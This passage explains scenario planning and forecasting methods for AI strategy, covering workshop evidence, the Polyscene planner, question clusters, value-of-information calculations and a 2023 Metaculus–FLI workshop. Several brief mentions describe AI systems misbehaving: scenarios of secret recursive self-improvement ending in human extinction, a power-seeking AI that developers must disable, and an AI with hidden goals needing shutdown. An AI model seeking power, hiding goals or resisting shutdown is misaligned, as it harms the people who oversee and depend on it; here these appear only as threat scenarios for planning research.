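Participants' opinions are also a poor guide to whether a workshop changed a decision. Crawford interviewed three people who had done scenario planning at work. All saw some value in it, but one recalled that the boss "always had the final say". Another, at a Scottish energy company, said that the chief executive and board made the decisions and that the process became political very quickly.

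Business results are also hard to interpret. Phadnis and colleagues cite a field study that linked scenario planning with faster growth and higher profits, but note that stronger companies may be more likely to use it. Companies tend to keep their strategic methods private, so researchers can't readily compare users with non-users.

### Evidence from AI workshops

A few researchers have run controlled tests of foresight workshops about AI. For *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026), Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia held ten workshops with 54 participants. Teams considered the possible effects of a companion chatbot and of an AI system that allocates kidneys for transplant. Some teams used foresight methods, such as the futures wheel, in which people start from a trend and repeatedly ask what would happen next. Others brainstormed freely. The study mainly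 compared teams that had help from AI with teams that did not.

AI help improved both the quality of the teams' work and their experience on the chatbot task, but it did little to improve quality on the kidney task, which requires more expertise. Participants used it more for organising ideas and choosing responses than for coming up with ideas. Govers and colleagues judged qualities such as whether the suggested effects were plausible and unusual. They didn't test whether a developer who took part would go on to build a safer system.

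Evidence from other AI exercises is weaker. Lempert and colleagues did not formally evaluate their Washington workshop, and the lessons from the game Intelligence Rising are its facilitators' impressions.

No government or company appears to have publicly reported changing a decision because of AI scenarios. JD Vance read *AI 2027*, but no known policy followed from it. Scenarios may still have influenced decisions, since officials and executives seldom explain in public how they decide. The British government could find out fairly easily by asking each department that uses the Government Office for Science's scenarios to record its plan beforehand and then list what it changed and why.

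### A program that generates scenarios

Computer scientists have begun to automate scenario writing, which makes it easier to check scenarios against real events. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) uses automated planning, in which a program looks for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting point to a goal. *Polyscene* replaces the goal with a limit on the number of events, so the program explores whatever could happen within that limit. An analyst supplies the possible events, what each one requires and changes, and what each actor wants.

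Cross-impact balance checks only whether the conditions in a scenario fit together, but the program Polyscene also checks every step leading to them. One example is a simplified version of Shell's position in 1972. In one story, war breaks out in the Middle East, the United States resupplies Israel and the oil producers impose an embargo. In another, the producers' cartel splits and the world economy grows. Polyscene rejects any story in which the cartel splits while an embargo is in force, because an embargo needs a united cartel.

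The program treats two stories as different scenarios only if they end differently on the factors the analyst cares about. Ten stories that end in the same war count as one scenario. This method, which Abdelwahed and colleagues call diversity planning, keeps a large set of scenarios from being mostly variations on one idea.

The test covered six countries, using data on their relations as of 1 January 2021. Six countries form 15 pairs, and each pair can be at war or at peace, which makes 32,768 combinations. With a limit of five events, the program produced eight scenarios, and five of the 15 pairs went to war in at least one of them. Three wars broke out among these countries by January 2026, and all three appeared in the scenarios.

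Five pairs picked at random would have about a 2% chance of including all three wars. But random choice is an easy standard to beat, because anyone following the news in 2021 could have listed the five most hostile pairs. Abdelwahed and colleagues also published their rules after the wars had begun, so hindsight may have influenced the rules even though the starting data were old.

A second test covered shipping routes. The scenarios for the Suez Canal included its blockage in March 2021 and the diversion of container ships away from the Red Sea that began in December 2023, but not the production stops of January 2024.

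These tests measure coverage, meaning whether the set included what happened. Adding scenarios easily improves coverage, and a set in which all 15 pairs went to war would have included every real war without helping anyone plan. The program also gives no probabilities. To use it for AI, an analyst would have to write rules for what AI systems could soon do and how governments would respond, and experts disagree about both. The program might be most useful for showing how each expert's rules change the set of possible futures, and an analyst could rerun it whenever a major model came out.

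### What carries over to AI strategy

The tournament's gains in accuracy may not extend to long-range questions about AI, because its questions stayed open for only 102 days on average. Kokotajlo (2019) made this point in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, two years before he wrote his own story about 2026. He thought the forecasters' habits were probably useful in general, but that the results didn't directly show whether anyone could predict advanced AI. He also considered storytelling an unpromising way to forecast by itself.

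In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) found that accuracy declined faster with time on subjects where experts had no advantage even in the shorter term. A strategist could therefore check whether AI specialists beat informed outsiders on questions about the next year before relying on the specialists' probabilities for 2040.

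The inflated probabilities that Tetlock found probably also occur in AI scenario exercises. They were worst when specialists imagined change in detail, as they must when working through detailed AI scenarios. The effect on forecast accuracy is less clear. Expecting more change might have helped forecasters who underestimated AI's progress on tests, but vivid stories of mass protest would probably make them overestimate public reactions even more. An organiser can at least ask for probabilities before and after a workshop, and question any that rose without new evidence.

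A preference for flexible plans could help or harm AI strategy. It would help a government that was about to spend its whole budget preparing for one date. But officials who left a workshop preferring to keep their options open might further delay work that is already late, such as building equipment to monitor data centres.

Researchers could test scenario methods on AI fairly quickly, because many questions about AI resolve within months. They could randomly assign officials to a scenario workshop, an equally long discussion without scenarios, or neither. Each official would make forecasts and divide a fixed budget among several safeguards. If the workshop's effect were as large as that of the tournament's training, about 70 people per group might be enough to detect it, but colleagues influence one another's answers, which would raise the number needed. Researchers could score the forecasts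 within a year, but judging the budgets would take longer.

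## Joining scenarios to forecasts

Tetlock's experiments showed that vivid scenarios can inflate experts' probability estimates, but he didn't conclude that planners should abandon scenarios. Scoblic and Tetlock (2020), in *A Better Crystal Ball*, argue that scenarios give too wide a view of the future to act on and that single forecasts give too narrow a view. They propose using forecasts to find out early which scenario is coming.

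### Clusters of questions

Analysts begin with a few contrasting scenarios. For each one, they write a cluster of precise questions whose answers will be known fairly soon. Forecasters assign probabilities to the possible answers and revise them as news arrives. If the forecasts across a whole cluster start moving the same way, policymakers have a reason to change strategy.

The essay's example uses four RAND scenarios for China in 2050, ranging from triumph to implosion. Questions where a "yes" would suggest triumph include whether China would control Itu Aba, an island that Taiwan holds, at the end of 2020, and whether China's economy would grow by more than 10% in 2023. If the forecast probability of China controlling the island rose from 10% to 20%, the US Navy would want to know immediately, but that change alone shouldn't settle what China will be like in 2050.

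Each question has to pass the "clairvoyance test", meaning a clairvoyant could answer it without asking for clarification. "Will AI become dangerous?" fails this test, while "Will a US federal law in force on 31 December 2028 allow an agency to block an AI training run?" comes much closer to passing.

Intelligence agencies already watch for warning signs such as large troop manoeuvres. Scoblic and Tetlock think question clusters improve on this. Precise wording leaves less room for argument, questions that could disprove a scenario reduce confirmation bias, and a varied cluster keeps analysts from relying too much on one sign. Most importantly, the forecast for an event can change before the event happens.

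For AI, that early warning may not come. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 leading human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem that year, but AI had solved one by November.

### One signpost and four archetypes

An invented example shows how a signpost changes the weights on the archetypes. The signpost is a law that lets a government block a training run, and each archetype starts at 25%. The planner first estimates how likely the law would be under each archetype, then calculates the last two columns from those estimates.

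| Archetype | Starting weight | Chance of the law in this future | Weight if the law passes | Weight if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued growth | 25% | 10% | 10% | 30% |
| Collapse | 25% | 10% | 10% | 30% |
| Discipline | 25% | 60% | 60% | 13% |
| Transformation | 25% | 20% | 20% | 27% |

Multiplying each scenario's starting weight by the chance of the law in that scenario gives 2.5, 2.5, 15 and 5 percentage points, so the law has a 25% chance overall. Discipline accounts for 15 of those 25 points, so its probability is 60% if the law passes. If the law fails, discipline accounts for 10 of the remaining 75 points, or 13%.

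The law is equally likely under growth and collapse, so it can't help the planner tell them apart. The planner would need another question, such as whether a war will stop chip production in Taiwan.

The weights can also change before the vote. If forecasters raise the chance of the law from 25% to 50%, the weight on discipline rises to about 37%, halfway between 13% and 60%. This assumes that whatever changed the forecasters' minds affects the weights only through the law. If they were reacting to a terrible accident, the planner would also have to consider how the accident itself affects the weights.

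Adding similar questions can create false confidence. For example, a second country might pass the same kind of law, with the same probability as the first in each archetype. If the two decisions are independent within each archetype, the probability of discipline rises from 60% to 86%. But if the second country always copies the first, its law adds no information and the probability should stay at 60%.

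The example also depends on how planners interpret the law. Like the 2026 proposals to slow AI down, it might fit the new equilibrium archetype better than discipline. A government's first use of the law to stop a large training run would be clearer evidence but would come later, a trade-off planners will often face when choosing signposts.

### Which questions are worth asking

Analysts can compare questions by their value of information, the amount by which learning the answer would reduce uncertainty on average. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, measure uncertainty in bits. A yes-or-no outcome with a 50% chance has 1 bit of uncertainty, and a certain outcome has none. For a probability *x*, the uncertainty is:

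H(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x)

Let *p* be the current probability of a scenario and *q* the chance that the answer to a question is "yes". A "yes" would change *p* to *p*₁, and a "no" would change it to *p*₀. Then:

Value of information = H(p) − [q × H(p₁) + (1 − q) × H(p₀)]

In the example, discipline starts at a probability of 25%, which gives 0.81 bits of uncertainty. If the law passes, the probability rises to 60% and the uncertainty rises to 0.97 bits, because 60% is closer to an even chance. If the law fails, the uncertainty falls to 0.57 bits. Weighted by the chance of each outcome, the average is 0.67 bits, so learning whether the law passes reduces uncertainty by about 0.14 bits on average.

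A question about a more dramatic event can be less informative if the event is unlikely. A worldwide ban on large training runs might raise the probability of discipline to 90%, but if the ban has only a 1% chance of happening, asking about it yields about 0.014 bits of information on average, a tenth as much. The question about Chinese growth above 10% has the same weakness, since China had last grown that fast in 2010.

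*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) used value of information to look for better questions about AI risk. Between May 2022 and October 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute team interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters. Each gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, defined as fewer than 5,000 people remaining. They then named events that would substantially change their answer and had at least a 10% chance of happening, in some cases given that an earlier event had happened. These sequences of events form the trees.

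The team turned the events into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and how each answer would change their view of extinction risk. The team then compared 13 of these questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 were more informative than any of the ten. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, the team's questions were nine times as informative on average. The table gives scores as a percentage of the most information a question could provide.

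| Question | Score |
|---|---|
| By 2050, does AI cause large-scale deaths, with an ineffective response? | 6.34% |
| By 2030, do AI systems take away many people's rights or property, for example by keeping 5% of voters out of a national election? | 3.55% |
| By 2050, do developers have to disable a power-seeking AI, at a cost of over $5 million? | 1.59% |
| Best platform question: does OpenAI's "superalignment" research succeed? | 0.28% |

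Even the best scores are low, which means forecasters expected to be nearly as uncertain after learning the answer as before. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports a similar result. Its concerned and sceptical participants differed by about 20 percentage points on the chance of an existential catastrophe, and the answer to one of the best short-term questions would narrow that gap by only about one point.

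The two highest-scoring questions are also about disasters. They may be informative, but a government that waited for either event would act too late to prevent serious harm. The superforecasters preferred questions about concrete harms, while the experts placed more value on questions about capabilities and whether developers had aligned AI. The experts' questions could give earlier warning, so a planner should probably include some even if superforecasters rate them lower.

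These scores are based on eight people's predictions of how their own views would change. Researchers can't check most of those predictions until the questions resolve, from 2030 onwards. The process also took more than 20 interviews, which is a lot of work for a subject that changes every few months.

Language models could write questions faster, but they aren't yet very good at choosing informative ones. Dai and colleagues gave eight models 293 questions from the prediction market Polymarket and asked them to propose, for each one, a smaller question that would resolve within a 30-day window. They then measured how far the market price of the original question moved around the time the smaller one was answered. More capable models did better, but even the leading ones tested, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, scored only slightly higher than a baseline that used random timing. Newer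 models may have improved.

### From a strategic question to a briefing

RAND and Metaculus turned the combination into a full procedure in *Integrated Strategic Forecasting* (2026), by Anca Agachi, Miriam Pasternak Jørgensen and Molly Hickman. A government preparing for AI companies to automate their own research could apply it as follows:

1. **Scoping.** The team agrees on the subject, the period, the objectives and who will use the results. Here, ministers might want to know whether to set up an AI inspectorate before 2030.
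2. **Scenarios.** The team writes contrasting scenarios by an ordinary scenario-planning method.
3. **Drivers and signals.** It breaks each scenario into drivers, smaller drivers and observable signals. One driver of transformation is automated research, and one signal is the share of research tasks that AI agents complete without help.
4. **Questions.** It turns the signals into questions that events can settle, and keeps those with the most value of information.
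5. **Map.** A diagram connects each question to its signal and driver, and shows which questions matter most.
6. **Updating.** The team feeds new probabilities, and the forecasters' reasons for them, back into the scenarios. A surprising answer prompts it to re-examine its assumptions.
7. **Briefing.** It tells policymakers what has changed, at a point in the planning or budget cycle when they can still act on it, and then starts again.

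The forecasters' reasons may be as useful to ministers as their numbers. Forecasters might lower their probability of automated research because of a technical obstacle or a shortage of chips, and the government would respond differently to each.

Some important signals, such as public confidence in institutions, are hard to measure. *Quantified Collective Intelligence*, an earlier Metaculus framework, suggests appointing a council of experts to agree on what such a signal means and when it has appeared. Planners could then ask forecasters about more than benchmarks, but the forecasters would be predicting the council's judgement.

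The paper describes the approach as exploratory, and nobody has yet shown that it improves officials' decisions. It is also difficult to sustain. The RAND Forecasting Initiative, which carried out the work, has closed. RAND keeps an archive of 298 scored questions, but nobody can add new forecasts. A government that wants to follow scenarios to 2040 would need to fund the forecasting until then.

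### The 2023 workshop on AI policy

Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute had tried a similar combination in the spring of 2023, shortly after the institute's open letter calling for a six-month pause in leading AI development. The organisers wrote four scenarios for 2030 around two uncertainties. One was the speed of takeoff and the related question of whether a single actor would lead. The other was whether companies and countries would cooperate or compete. The scenarios fit roughly into this grid:

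| | Cooperation | Competition |
|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff or one leader | *Gatekeeper*: an international organisation controls the only superintelligent AI and prevents rivals | *Crash on Takeoff*: a company secretly starts recursive self-improvement, and humanity is extinct by 2030 |
| Slower takeoff, several leaders | *The Pause Perdures*: society chooses to keep AI at about the level of GPT-5 | *Accelerando, Diminuendo*: people delegate more and more to rival AI systems, and the population starts to fall |

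Experts named developments that would push the world towards each scenario and ranked them. The organisers matched about 20 of these indicators with possible US policies and agreements between AI companies, then wrote forecasting questions. Most asked how likely a policy was if some event happened, or how likely a dangerous development was if a policy was in place. About 20 people took part, and five or six answered each question on average. Metaculus reported these medians:

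| Event | Median forecast |
|---|---|
| Limits on computing power by 2027 | 15% |
| Required reporting of large training runs by 2026 | 15% |
| Chip software that tracks how owners use the chips, by 2028 | 7% |
| US–China treaty on transparency over large training runs by 2030 | 16% |
| Joint commitment by three of the largest AI companies to constrain development or deployment, before 2027 | 50% |
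| A for-profit company develops the first transformative AI | 70% |
| AI kills more than 10% of people by 2030 | 2% |
| "Moderate" AI catastrophe by 2030 | 80% |

The 80% figure is less alarming than it looks, because a disaster counted as a moderate catastrophe if it led a head of state or senior minister from one of the UN Security Council's five permanent members to express concern publicly. Participants thought such an event by 2025 would raise the chance of US limits on computing power by then from 10% to 30%.

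The reporting requirement came within months, in October 2023, when President Biden ordered developers to report their largest training runs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so a planner who had taken it as a sign that *The Pause Perdures* was coming would have had to reverse that judgement 15 months later.

The workshop's main policy finding was about AI agents that improve the software around them by calling language models through an API, the interface programs use to access a model. Participants put the chance of such recursive self-improvement at 90% without API restrictions, 67% with them, and 60% if the United States also banned the open release of powerful models. They gave API restrictions a 7% chance of being in place by 2027, and both policies together a 5% chance.

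Together, these medians imply that API restrictions would achieve little on their own. Of 1,000 imagined futures, 70 have API restrictions, and 50 of those also have the ban on open release. Self-improvement happens in about 47 of the 70 (67%) and in 30 of the 50. It therefore happens in about 17 of the 20 futures that have API restrictions alone, or 85%, which is not far below the original 90%. Medians from five or six people can't support much precision, but a policymaker who read only the 67% figure could easily choose the wrong policy.

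Like cross-impact matrices, these conditional forecasts don't show what either policy would cause, because a government that adopted both might already be unusually worried about AI and be taking many other precautions.

One remedy is to forecast many combinations of circumstances and compare those that differ only in the policy. Ten yes-or-no circumstances have 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a workshop but feasible with AI forecasters. But when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI forecasters about a year ago, the forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. According to Alexander, the institute is now using the strategy game *Freeciv* to study the problem, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what difference it makes.

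### Two signals from 2026

Two reports from autumn 2026 show how hard it is to interpret a signpost. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October its agents completed without help 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. This increase looks like evidence for the transformation scenario.

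Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

If OpenAI's result is twice as likely under transformation as under the other archetypes, it raises the probability of transformation from 25% to 40%. If DeepMind's result is half as likely under transformation as under the others, it lowers the probability back to 25%. A planner who read only DeepMind's report would put it at 14%. These ratios are guesses, but they show how much a planner's estimate can depend on which company the planner follows.

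Both reports could also be right, because they measure different things. Agents might complete half of the shorter tasks while overall progress still depends on computing power, long experiments and people's choices about what to try. Success rates at OpenAI varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models. DeepMind's account later became less clear. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the lab, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains.

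RAND's review of AGI forecasts suggests reconsidering long timelines once AI automates more than half of AI research. OpenAI's 46% figure covers only tasks of a certain length that staff gave to agents at one company, so it isn't directly comparable with that threshold. Sarma and colleagues recommend that companies develop standard measures of research automation, though they expect individual companies to be reluctant to share them. Until such measures exist, a government could require evidence from at least two companies before acting on the threshold, and say in advance which measures it will accept.

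### When to act

Some actions are useful in every scenario. For example, a government can start immediately on keeping hospitals and power grids able to run without AI. Under continued growth, this limits the damage from a cyberattack. In a collapse that destroys data centres, it keeps services going. In a disciplined society, it lets regulators withdraw an unsafe system, and during a transformation, it would help people shut down an AI with hidden goals.

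Other actions make sense only in some futures, and a planner can tie them to a trigger. Whether to wait depends on the cost of acting late. Take an inspectorate that costs £10 million and would be worth £60 million in a disciplined future but nothing in the others. With the probabilities in the signpost example, the average net benefit is:

- Start now: 0.25 × 60 − 10 = £5 million
- Start only if the law passes, with no loss from the delay: 0.25 × (0.6 × 60 − 10) = £6.5 million
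- Start only if the law passes, when the delay halves the benefit: 0.25 × (0.6 × 30 − 10) = £2 million

Waiting is better here only if the delay reduces the benefit by less than a sixth. For many AI safeguards the reduction would probably be larger, because inspectors need training and engineers need time to build equipment.

A trigger also has to come early enough. In the backcasting example, the steps towards verifying a limit on AI training take an estimated total of about 39 months, so a warning one year ahead would be far too late. Planners can gain time by acting on a forecast instead of waiting for the event. They might start hiring inspectors when forecasters put the chance of the law at 40%. For triggers that depend on AI capability, they should choose a lower threshold, since forecasters have tended to underestimate how fast AI improves.

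### Futures without a question

Forecasters can only answer questions about scenarios that someone has thought of. None of the four scenarios from the 2023 workshop has rival companies steadily improving AI while people stay in control, although that is a fairly ordinary version of continued growth. Foresight Institute later wrote two more pathways, one based on powerful AI tools with limited independence and the other on decentralised, defensive technology. It worked with Metaculus to turn milestones from both into forecasting questions.

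Updating the weights can also hide a missing scenario. If an event had a 2% chance under each of the four archetypes and then happens, every weight stays at 25%, even though the event was very unlikely under all of them.

A planner can reduce this problem by reserving some weight for "none of these". If the planner gives that category 10% and assumes it would produce such a surprise 20% of the time, the surprise would raise its weight to about 53%. The 20% is only a guess, because nobody can say what an unimagined future contains, but a rise that large would be a good reason to stop updating the old scenarios and write a new one.
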